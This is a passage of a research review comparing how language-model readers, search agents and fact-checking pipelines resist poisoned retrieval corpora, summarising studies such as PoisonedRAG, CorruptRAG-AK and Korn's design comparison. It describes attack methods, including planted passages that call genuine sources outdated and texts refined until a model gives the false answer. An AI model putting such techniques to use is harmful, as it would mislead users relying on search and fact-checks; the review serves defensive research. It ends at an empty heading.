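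The studies that planted false evidence for language models did not test trained classifiers. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tests seven language models and reports relative accuracy losses of 44–83% with its most refined fabricated evidence. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives four prompting methods the same three documents per claim and replaces none, one, two or all three with planted ones. With a single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy fell from 52.7% on clean evidence to 1.9–14.7%, depending on the attack, when all three documents were planted.

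In Du and colleagues' comparable condition, the trained classifiers scored 21–29%. These scores don't show that the classifiers are safer, because *GPE* uses six labels instead of three, different claims and more recent attacks. A fair test would give KGAT and a language model the same five selected sentences for each FEVER claim and count how often each outputs "supported".

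## Whether larger language model readers resist planted passages

Language model readers range from under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions. Switching to a larger reader might be an easy defence against planted passages, because a larger model has learned more facts in training. Du and colleagues suspected that such facts made some false claims seem less plausible to their classifiers. But a larger model may also follow the retrieved passages more closely and decline to answer less often, and both would help the attacker.

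### Two opposed expectations

There is good evidence that larger models recall more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested 38 models on scholarly references, recall improved with the number of parameters and with how often a topic appears in the training data. The paper predicts that larger models will gain mainly on rarer topics. A small model may never have learned that the first Starrcade took place in 1983. If a larger model has, the planted date of 1988 contradicts what it learned.

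The evidence is mixed on whether larger or better models follow their context more faithfully. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), nine open-weight models turned structured data into text. The larger ones were generally more faithful to the data, and false data lowered faithfulness by only about 1% of the scale. A reader that reports a planted passage this faithfully gives the attacker's answer. In contrast, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that better models were less faithful to sources that make false or harmful claims. It traces this to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

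It is also unclear whether larger models decline to answer less often. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b refused less often than Llama 4 Scout, but those models come from different companies. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that smaller models refused less often on questions about events after their training data ends. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 invented answers to 40% of these questions at 8 billion parameters, 50% at 70 billion and 27% at 405 billion.

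Success given exposure, $S$, depends on how many of the exposed claims the reader already has the truth about. Let $K$ be that share, $S_K$ the attack's success on those claims and $S_U$ its success on the rest. Then

$$S=K\cdot S_K+(1-K)\cdot S_U.$$

Suppose every reader gives the attacker's answer on 40% of the claims it has learned the truth about ($S_K$) and 80% of the claims it hasn't ($S_U$). A small model that has learned the truth about 30% of the claims then gives the attacker's answer on 68% of them, and a larger model that has learned 60% gives it on 56%. Neither model has learned the truth about last week's events ($K = 0$), so both give the attacker's answer on 80% of claims about them. Larger models would do better on new claims only if they had a lower $S_U$, for example because they were better at noticing suspicious passages.

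### PoisonedRAG's eight readers

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced the attack of that name, compared eight readers in question answering. The figures below are for the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever, and are percentages of 100 target questions per dataset.

| Reader | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 95 | 98 | 91 |
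| Vicuna-7B | 88 | 94 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| Vicuna-33B | 91 | 96 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 92 |
| PaLM 2 | 97 | 99 | 91 |

Attack success shows no trend with model size. Of the three Vicuna models, the middle-sized one had the highest attack success rate on every dataset. Llama-2-7B's rate was about as high as that of PaLM 2, which the paper lists at 540 billion parameters. With 100 questions, a gap of a few points could be chance. The measure counts any output that contains the false answer as a success. When the researchers read the outputs themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

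The readers had little room to differ because the attacker planted five texts per question, enough to fill all five retrieved places. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages came from the attacker, so the readers received almost no genuine evidence. The attacker had also tested each text on a language model beforehand, generating up to 50 new versions until the model gave the false answer.

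Testing readers with one planted passage is more informative than testing them with five, because five might mislead even a much better reader nearly as often as a weaker one. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), Mistral-7B gave the false answer to 72% of target questions from Natural Questions with one planted passage and to 98% with five.

Changing how the system searched for and checked information affected attack success more than changing the reader. On Natural Questions, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 77–78% of the time against Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages or their own answers, and 72% of the time against an agent that could search repeatedly.

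### gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B as search agents

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* compares two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, 20B and 120B. Both acted as search agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that each describe an entity by several clues, so an agent has to search repeatedly to find it. The researchers collected wrong answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models and, after filtering, had 641 questions with a plausible false answer. gpt-oss-120B then wrote documents supporting the false answers.

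In the first test, the researchers inserted a planted document directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches, so the agent always received it. Both agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of the questions, whichever search returned the document. Accuracy fell from over 20% without an attack to nearly zero. The larger agent recovered slightly when the document appeared in the fourth or fifth search. Both agents searched less after reading the document and reported more confidence in their answers.

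In the second test, the agents had to find the planted documents themselves, using BM25 on a collection of over 100,000 clean documents. With one planted document per question, gpt-oss-120B gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Salesforce reports only "similar trends" for gpt-oss-20B and doesn't report how often the agents found the planted documents. If gpt-oss-120B gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time when it found the planted document, as in the first test, it found the document for about 29% of the questions.

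Salesforce published the experiment on its own blog, where it also promotes a product for protecting agents, and not in a peer-reviewed paper. The 80% figure is approximate, so the larger and smaller models' results could differ by several points. The larger model also read documents it had written itself, which may have made them more convincing to it.

The experiment is still informative about facts the models have not learned. Even with a search tool and no attack, the larger agent answered only about one question in five correctly, so neither model is likely to have known most of the answers in advance. The 80% therefore mainly estimates $S_U$, and a sixfold difference in parameters did not visibly change it.

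### When the model has learned the true answer

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models from four families by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asking about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Across six kinds of facts, the rank correlation between model size and this rate was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the rate always rose with size.

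Part of this correlation comes from $K$. The correlation was 0.81 on questions about who wrote a book, but GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the writers even without a false statement. The correlations were only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, where models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the facts. Size therefore seems to help less once most of the models can recall the fact.

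*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of size within two older model families, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy irrelevant words from the prompt.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single planted false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, with a median increase of 19 points. But larger models may still be better at resisting longer text. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) tested several poisoning attacks on Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every attack became less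 effective as model size increased.

In one study, larger models were slightly more likely to follow false context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models a false rule, for example from physics or statistics, with worked examples that follow it, and then asked a question that requires the real rule. They counted only answers that matched one of the two rules. Among Qwen3 models without post-training, the share that followed the real rule fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion.

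Removing the worked examples raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5. The larger models were also much better at learning from examples in general, so the false examples probably misled them more. Planted articles seldom contain worked examples, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary false passages.

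A model's family and post-training can matter as much as its size. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, instruction post-training raised Ministral's rate of memorised answers by 21 points on average, while post-training lowered Qwen3's by 13. Rewording the question alone could change Qwen3-14B's rate by up to 95 points. A comparison that uses one prompt and one model from each company therefore can't show whether size made the difference.

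Being able to recognise a false claim also does not guarantee that a very large model will resist fabricated evidence for it. *The Facade of Truth* tests models on false claims grouped by difficulty. Without fabricated evidence, GPT-5 recognised 99.6% of the easy claims and 95.3% of the hard ones as false. With evidence that the attacker had refined over five rounds, it recognised 62.6% and 24.6%. GPT-5 had judged nearly all the claims in both groups correctly without the evidence, so its ability to recognise them as false can't explain the larger drop on the hard ones. Its knowledge may have been less secure on those claims. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a model's resistance depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data.

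Smaller models can lose nearly all their accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Llama 3 8B answered 81.6% of health questions correctly without any documents, and 0.4% after reading one document of the most hostile kind.

### Reasoning effort and competing evidence

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much reasoning they do. Varying this setting gives a cleaner comparison than varying size because the model stays the same. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models at two levels of effort on multiple-choice medical questions, with one false claim supporting a wrong option added to the prompt. The figures below cover only the questions that the model answered correctly without the claim, and show the percentage it got wrong with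 the claim.

| Model | Change in effort | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none to medium | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low to medium | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low to high | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal to medium | 37.5 | 54.0 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a little and hurt both Gemini models. A model can evidently use the extra steps to work out the consequences of a false premise as well as to question it. (Another Gemini model had written the false claims, but claims written by GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

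The stronger Gemini model was easier to mislead. When shown no false claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 71–78% for Flash-Lite, which is presumably smaller. But Pro changed more of its correct answers when shown false claims. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but Pro should have had fewer of these.

This ranking reversed when Zhou and colleagues gave both Gemini models a search tool on a set of especially hard questions. Attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.5% to 16.1%, while Flash-Lite's rate with search was still 40.7%. Honest evidence also helped without a search tool. Averaged over all the models, attack success was 51.5% with a single false claim but 18.7% when the prompt also contained a true statement for the correct option and false statements for all the remaining options. A stronger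 reader may therefore help most when it receives honest passages along with the planted ones, which almost never happened in *PoisonedRAG*.

Even strong models often fail to resolve cases in which some of the evidence is misinformation. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the best of seven models resolved 61.5% of such cases.

### Claims that no model could have learned

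People most need fact-checking for recent claims, where a model's training helps least. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models performed significantly worse on claims that postdate their training data. Larger models do not reliably indicate when they lack the facts. In *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese fact-checking test, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B also tended to invent facts in their explanations.

Neither of these studies planted evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It asked ten search agents for product recommendations after adding pages that promote invented brands, which no model can already know about. The figures below are the percentages of exposed queries on which the agent's final answer presented an invented brand favourably, averaged over three kinds of planted pages. The warning told the agents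 to be cautious about such pages.

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 61.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.5 | 24.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.2 | 40.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.8 | 51.1 |

The smallest Qwen model did best by a wide margin. It is also the newest, so better training may have outweighed the difference in size. The largest uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so its total size is a poor measure of the computation behind an answer. With the standard prompt, it did no better than the 35-billion-parameter model, although the warning helped it more. The differences between companies were just as irregular. With the warning, the rate was 18.0% for Kimi K3 and 23.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, but 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the warning made little difference.

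Reasoning had a clearer effect. Bi and colleagues ran two of the models on the same queries with reasoning on and off. With the standard prompt, reasoning lowered the rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. With the warning, it lowered the rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. One possible reason reasoning helped these models, but not Gemini in the medical test, is that these agents could search for further evidence while they reasoned.

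Larger readers probably resist planted passages better on facts that appear often in their training data. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the fourfold difference comes from older models with at most 13 billion parameters that read false statements rather than retrieved articles. On facts the models had not learned, size alone has shown no clear benefit. Attack success was about 80% for both gpt-oss models, and resistance among the Qwen models did not follow size. A fact-checker for recent claims would probably gain more from a reader that can reason and find independent evidence than from one with more parameters.

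## One corpus read in a single pass, in a loop, by debate and by recursion

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four designs under the same attacks. The language model either reads ten passages once (single-pass), searches again when it is unsure (loop), debates with copies of itself (debate), or works through whole articles with code (recursive). The task was question answering, not fact-checking. Every design used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and was tested on 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with 2.68 million Wikipedia passages to search and one planted passage per question. Among questions that each design answered correctly without an attack, the stronger attack succeeded on 81.9% with the single-pass design and 24.4% with the recursive one.

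### Four designs with one model

All four designs search with the dense retriever Contriever. The single-pass reader gets the ten highest-ranked passages in one prompt and answers. It has no instruction to compare passages, and it can't search again.

The search agent has two tools. One takes a query and returns ten passages, and the other fetches a passage by its identifier. The agent can use both any number of times before it answers.

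The debate design is MADAM-RAG, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. It gives each retrieved passage to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that passage alone. An aggregator, also a copy of the model, combines the replies into one answer with an explanation. In round $t$, copy $i$ then replies again:

$$r_i^{(t)}=\mathcal{L}_i\big(q,\,d_i,\,y^{(t-1)},\,e^{(t-1)}\big)$$

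Here $q$ is the question, $d_i$ is the copy's own passage, and $y^{(t-1)}$ and $e^{(t-1)}$ are the aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round. The debate ends when the replies stop changing or after a fixed number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues built this system partly for questions with several valid answers. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, it should give both 1963, for the basketball player, and 1956, for a professor of the same name, but reject 1998, which is false. Reading each passage separately stops the more common answer from crowding out the rarer one, but it could also preserve a false answer that appears in only one planted passage.

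The recursive design comes from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model first gets only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces, and the session returns a shortened version of the output. The code can also call another copy of the model on any piece, thousands of times if necessary, and store the replies. For a question about when Starrcade began, the code might find every passage that contains the name, have a copy of the model extract the year from each, and compare the years.

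To fill the variable, Korn retrieved the top 100 passages and loaded every passage of the Wikipedia articles they came from, typically about 2,600 in total. The combined text was longer than 128,000 tokens in around 90% of cases, and its median length was about 212,000 tokens.

### Success on questions each design can answer

Korn tested two kinds of planted passage, both giving the same false answer. One is a plain false passage of 80 to 120 words in the style of an encyclopedia, with nothing added to raise its rank. The other uses CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. This passage opens with the question and then describes sources with the correct answer as outdated.

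The search returned the "outdated" passage for nearly every question but often missed the plain one. The attack success rates below are percentages of the questions that each design answered correctly on the clean collection. For the plain passage, they include only those questions where the design retrieved it.

| Design | Correct answers, clean collection | Attack success, "outdated" passage | Attack success, plain passage |
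|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 92.0 | 81.9 | 49.3 |
| Search agent | 92.4 | 43.8 | 14.9 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 |

Three of the designs are about equally accurate on the clean collection, so general ability doesn't explain their differences under attack. The agent and the recursive reader resisted the plain passage about equally well. The "outdated" passage succeeded nearly three times as often as the plain one against the agent, but its success rate against the recursive reader was only 8 points higher.

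The search returns the "outdated" passage more often, and the passage's wording may also be more persuasive. To separate these effects, Korn compared the two attacks on questions where the search returned both passages. Over all 921 questions, the "outdated" passage succeeded 50.2 points more often against the single-pass reader, and the difference in content accounted for 32.2 of those points. Content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points for the agent and 8.2 of 8.4 for the recursive reader, but had no clear effect for debate.

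Korn attributes the content effect to the claim that other sources are outdated. This is plausible, since *DenialRAG*'s planted corrections of the true answer also stayed effective among many clean passages. But the "outdated" passage is also much shorter than the plain one, repeats the question, and names the correct answer to reject it. Adding only the remark about outdated sources to the plain passage would be a cleaner test.

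### Higher exposure with fewer successful attacks

The plain false passage reached the single-pass reader on about 61.5% of the questions and the recursive reader on about 94.5%, because the recursive reader loads whole articles, including passages that the search ranked too low. Yet the attack succeeded less often with the recursive reader, on 18.7% of all questions compared with 32.8% for the single-pass reader.

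Success given exposure explains the reversal. It was 52.1% for the single-pass reader and 18.9% for the recursive reader. (These rates are slightly higher than those in the table above because they include questions that the design got wrong without an attack.) Multiplying exposure by success given exposure gives

$$0.615\times0.521=0.320\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.945\times0.189=0.179.$$

The single-pass reader received the planted passage on about 566 questions and gave the attacker's answer on 295 of them. The recursive reader received it on about 870 questions and gave the attacker's answer on 164. The remaining 0.8 percentage points in each reader's overall rate come from questions where the planted passage did not reach it.

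| Design | Exposure | Success given exposure | Product | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Search agent | 61.5% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Debate | 61.5% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| Recursive | 94.5% | 18.9% | 17.9% | 18.7% |

If the single-pass reader had received the planted passage as often as the recursive reader did, its attack success rate would have been about 49%. With the single-pass reader's exposure, the recursive reader's rate would have been about 12%, almost the same as the agent's. The agent did best overall against the plain passage because it had the lower exposure and the attack had a low success rate when the agent did receive the passage.

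The 94.5% depends partly on how the experiment was set up. Korn grouped each planted passage with a genuine Wikipedia article, so loading that article also loaded the planted text. This setup fits an attacker who edits an existing page. A planted page with its own title would have to reach the top 100 by itself, which would probably happen less often.

Exposure also has a looser meaning for the recursive reader. A run counts as exposed if the planted passage was anywhere in the stored text, even if the model's code never printed the passage or sent it to a copy. Korn doesn't report which passages each run inspected. If the code skipped the planted passage in half of the exposed cases, the attack's success rate among cases where the model read it could be as high as 38%. Some of the recursive reader's resistance may therefore come from its code acting as a second search that filters out the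 passage, rather than from better judgement of what it read.

### Wrong answers and double answers

Korn counts an attack as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer and does not settle on the correct one, so a response that lists both without choosing can count as a success. The figures below show how the designs handled the "outdated" passage, as percentages of all 921 questions.

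| Design | Correct | Wrong | Several answers, no choice | No answer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 16.5 | 72.6 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 83.0 |
| Search agent | 51.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 45.9 |
| Debate | 26.8 | 1.5 | 52.2 | 19.4 | 51.9 |
| Recursive | 69.1 | 29.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 27.0 |

Debate committed to a wrong answer on only 14 questions. Its attack success rate of 51.9% consists almost entirely of responses that list both answers. The agent and the recursive reader committed to wrong answers equally often, so most of the 19-point gap between their attack success rates comes from the agent's double answers. Korn says the recursive reader has the smallest share of wrong answers, but in the paper's figures its share is level with the agent's and far larger than debate's.

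This matters for fact-checking, where a double answer corresponds roughly to a verdict of "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". An attacker who needs the verdict "supported" would not get it, and may find the agent as hard to defeat as the recursive reader. The recursive reader is clearly better for a user who wants the correct answer, with 69.1% correct compared to the agent's 51.5%.

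The tie between the agent and the recursive reader is approximate, because GPT-5-mini also sorted the responses into these categories. Its labels matched the human labels on 86.5% of the 384 responses that Korn checked. About a quarter of the responses it labelled as listing several answers belonged in another category. The four designs write in different formats, and the check was too small to show whether the errors favoured one of them.

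In one of Korn's examples, the question is who became chief executive of the Indian company Wipro in 2016. The planted passage named Rishad Premji, and the single-pass reader repeated the name. The agent found that one document contradicted several others and gave the majority's answer, Abid Ali Neemuchwala. The recursive reader also gave Neemuchwala, while debate listed both men. Counting sources this way works against a single planted passage, but several planted passages could form the majority.

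When the agent did give a wrong answer, it often repeated the attack's wording. Terms such as "outdated" appeared in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the single-pass reader and 39% for the recursive reader. Korn suggests that repeated searching gives the model more chances to pick up this language. A simpler explanation is that the agent's responses are longer because it describes its search, while the single-pass reader sometimes gives only a name.

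### Debate without an attack

The debate design performed poorly even on the clean collection. It listed several answers for 29.6% of the questions and gave none for 11.7%, a combined non-answer rate of 41.4% before rounding. Its 45.5% attack success rate therefore covers only the roughly 521 questions it could answer, which may be easier than the rest.

Korn's version also differs from the published description in that the copies see one another's raw replies between rounds, not the aggregator's summary. The code that Wang and colleagues released does the same. Korn also used a different model. Wang and colleagues reported gains of up to 15.8 percentage points on FaithEval, a test of resistance to misinformation. In their tests with a Llama model, the aggregator accounted for 19 points of accuracy and the additional rounds for 5.3. Korn's results are therefore weak evidence about debate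 in general.

They do help explain why the claim about outdated sources had no clear effect. Each copy reads one passage, so the copy with the planted passage has nothing to compare it with and will usually report the false answer, however the passage is worded. The aggregator then weighs that reply against the others, and it often kept both answers. In another of Korn's examples, it kept both even though seven copies gave the correct answer and only one gave the false one.

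### More evidence or better reasoning

The planted passage was one of ten for the single-pass reader and one of about 2,600 for the recursive reader. The recursive reader may have resisted the attacks because it had more genuine evidence or because it reasoned better. Korn acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The number of passages that state the correct answer matters more than the total number of passages. The way Korn selected questions guarantees only one such passage among the top ten. In the poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, most Natural Questions queries returned only one correct text in the top five. The single-pass reader may therefore often have had to choose between one false passage and one or two correct ones. Whole articles probably repeat the correct answer more often, although most of the 2,600 passages would be irrelevant to the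 question.

The correct texts that Zhang and colleagues added to their collection weakened CorruptRAG-AK as well as PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG-AK's success against a single-pass reader fell from 88% to 50% with five correct texts per question and to 20% with 30. Some of the drop comes from planted texts falling out of the top five, but adding correct texts alone could produce a difference as large as the one between Korn's single-pass and recursive readers.

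Korn argues that dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the recursive reader resisted the plain passage despite retrieving it more often. This argument is weak because loading whole articles increases both the chance of including the planted passage and the amount of genuine text around it, so dilution would produce the same result.

The original tests of recursive models offer some indirect evidence. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran their system with and without letting the model call copies of itself. On research questions that each came with 1,000 documents, GPT-5 scored 88.0% without these calls and 91.3% with them. OpenCode, a coding agent, reached 94.0% when the text was in a file it could search. The calls helped much more on tasks that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text, where the score rose from 43.9% to 58.0%.

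Most items in Natural Questions need only one fact, so they are closer to the research questions than to the pairwise task. This suggests that searching a large text with code may contribute more to the recursive reader's performance than recursion does. However, none of these tests included planted text, and they used a stronger main model than Korn did. A direct test, as Korn proposes, would give the same 2,600 passages to a model with a very long context window, without code or recursion.

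### Exposure in later searches

Korn counted the agent as exposed only if its first search returned the planted passage. Later searches could also return it, so the 61.5% exposure rate is a minimum. This doesn't affect the measured attack success rate, which covers all 921 questions. The first search missed the planted passage on about 355 questions, and the agent gave the attacker's answer on roughly 8 of them. The single-pass reader, which had no later searches, did so on about 7. Later searches therefore seem to have caused very few successful attacks.

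If the agent's true exposure was higher, its success rate given exposure was lower than 17.1%. With a true exposure of 75%, for example, that rate would be at most about 15%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the "outdated" passage, since the first search nearly always returned it.

### Familiar facts and a fixed attack

GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the answers in Natural Questions during training, and Korn didn't test it without documents in any of the 12 experiments. Korn expects these memorized answers to affect all four designs about equally, except that the agent may rely less on memory because it is instructed to search. On recent claims, all four designs would probably be easier to mislead. The differences between them could also shrink if the agent and the recursive reader partly used remembered facts to decide which passages to trust.

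Questions with short correct answers were more vulnerable. The "outdated" passage succeeded against all four designs on 119 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 15 characters, and failed against all four on 114 questions, where the median was 56. Many false claims concern a name or a date, as the Starrcade claim does, so they may resemble the more vulnerable group.

The attacker did not adapt to any of the designs. The paper that introduced CorruptRAG-AK tested it only on a pipeline that retrieves once and then generates an answer, and Korn gave the same text to all four designs. An attacker who knew that the target was an agent or a recursive reader could tailor the text to that design, so the lower rates are not guaranteed to hold.

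Korn's paper is a single-author preprint that covers one model and one dataset. Its question counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports 921 questions after removing 229 unsuitable ones from about 1,070, which would leave only about 841. Elsewhere it gives the starting number as 1,150, which fits. The main differences are too large to be chance. Under the "outdated" attack, for example, the 95% confidence intervals are 40.5–47.2% for the agent and 21.6–27.3% for the recursive reader. Korn has published the code and data, so other researchers can check the results.

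Time and cost may decide which design is practical. The median time per question was 6.4 seconds for the single-pass reader, 11.0 for the agent, 79.5 for the recursive reader and 337 for debate, whose copies ran one after another. Korn roughly estimates the cost per question at 0.1 cents for the agent and 6.3 cents for the recursive reader. Korn recommends the agent where the main risk is ordinary errors in the collection.

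### Six other pipelines in RAG Security Bench

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, partly checks these results. It also uses question answering and Contriever, but with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Its retrieval scores imply that the attacker planted five texts per question, enough to fill all five retrieved places. The figures below are CorruptRAG-AK's success rates on Natural Questions before and after the researchers added correct texts to the collection.

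| Pipeline | How it works | Original | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Searches once, then answers | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| AAR (sequential) | The same, with a different retriever | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| SuRe (branching) | Summarises the evidence for several candidate answers and picks one | 63% | 19% | 7% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | First decides whether the question needs a search | 83% | 42% | 19% |
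| IRCoT (loop) | Uses its draft as the next query until the draft contains an answer | 87% | 39% | 18% |
| RQ-RAG (loop) | Splits the question into simpler ones | 73% | 25% | 10% |
| FLARE (loop) | Answers from memory and searches only if it is unsure | 12% | 4% | 2% |

Both studies found that attack success can vary widely between designs facing the same planted text. In both, the basic pipeline was among the most vulnerable, and comparing alternatives before answering, as SuRe and Korn's agent do in different ways, helped. An elaborate pipeline isn't necessarily safer, though. In Zhang and colleagues' results, RQ-RAG was less vulnerable than the basic pipeline to CorruptRAG-AK but more vulnerable to the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, with an attack success rate of 70% compared with 62%.

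FLARE's low rate comes mostly from avoiding the planted text, because it does not search when the model is confident in its own answer. This protects facts the model has learned but would do little for recent claims. It also limits the benefit of correct evidence. With 30 correct texts added and PoisonedRAG as the attack, FLARE answered 77% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the basic pipeline.

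Korn also uses the benchmark to argue that the choice of design matters more than most defences added to a basic pipeline. Five of the seven defences that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success by less than the 58-point gap between Korn's single-pass and recursive readers. Of the other two, RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, lowered it from 88% to 26%, and TrustRAG, the clustering filter, lowered it to 4%. But TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, including genuine ones, and its accuracy was usually more than 20 points below that of an undefended system without an attack.

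The studies differ most on searching in a loop. Korn's agent had about half the single-pass reader's attack success rate, while IRCoT did no better than the basic pipeline on the original collection. One likely reason is that IRCoT stops as soon as its draft contains an answer, and a planted passage supplies one after the first search. Another is that IRCoT was tested with five planted texts, which left almost no genuine evidence in its results, while Korn's agent was tested with only one. With five more correct texts per question in the collection, IRCoT's attack success rate was 11 points below the basic pipeline's. Repeated searching therefore seems to help mainly when it can return genuine passages and the model compares them before settling on an answer.

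## Fact-checking agents that split a claim into questions

Like Korn's agent, some automated fact-checkers search repeatedly, but they first split the claim into questions and then search for each one separately. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, planted evidence against two such agents, InFact and DEFAME, and a baseline that searches once for the claim itself. The agents resisted text written for the whole claim better than the baseline did. Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker wrote text for the questions the agents were likely to ask.

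### How InFact and DEFAME check a claim

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes both agents. InFact's language model first writes ten questions that would help settle the claim. For each question, it composes search queries, reads up to five results and writes an answer. It then derives a verdict from all the answers. InFact is DEFAME adapted for a fact-checking competition, where it came first out of 21 systems.

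DEFAME keeps a running report on the claim and works in rounds, rather than writing a list of questions in advance. In each round, the language model plans searches for the missing information, runs them, adds a summary of the useful results to the report, reasons through the evidence and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", another round begins, up to three in total. Any other verdict ends the search, so a convincing planted passage in the first round could prevent a second round.

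He et al. illustrate the difference from the baseline with the false claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The letter came from Scoopertino, a website that publishes satirical news about Apple. Suppose an attacker plants a passage in which Connery's friends confirm that he wrote it. The baseline searches for the claim's wording, which this passage matches closely. An agent may also ask what kind of source first published the letter. The friends' testimony doesn't answer that question, so the search is more likely to return genuine pages that identify Scoopertino as satire. The agent can then reject the claim even if the planted passage has misled it on other questions.

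### The test collection and the three measures

The claims come from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims investigated by 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has its own collection of web pages found through Google Search, with an average of 823 clean items. He and colleagues added planted items equal to 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of that number, about 8, 16, 33 or 66 per claim. Each planted item was at most 30 words long. Even the smallest amount is more than the five planted passages per claim that Wu and colleagues used against fact-checkers.

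All three systems used the same dense retriever, which returned five passages per search, and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each system, He and colleagues kept only the claims that it had correctly judged true or false before the attack. This left 265 claims for the baseline, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Of the 500 original claims, 427 were true or false, so each system was right on 62–64% of those. Splitting the claim therefore hardly improved accuracy in this set-up.

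He and colleagues report three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of these claims on which the attack reverses the verdict, from "refuted" to "supported" or the other way round.
- The system fail rate is the share on which the verdict becomes wrong in any way, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".
- The successful injection rate is the planted share of all the passages that the system retrieves.

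The last of these sets a lower limit on exposure. If planted text makes up 80% of the retrieved passages on average across claims, at least 80% of the claims must be exposed.

The attack success rate combines true and false claims. Of the 427 claims, 305 are false, so the rate probably reflects mostly false claims that the system came to accept. Attacks on trained classifiers were also easier in that direction. The rate may include some random changes, because the language models ran at a temperature of 1.0, where their output varies from run to run. He and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed in a second run without planted text.

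### Text written for the whole claim

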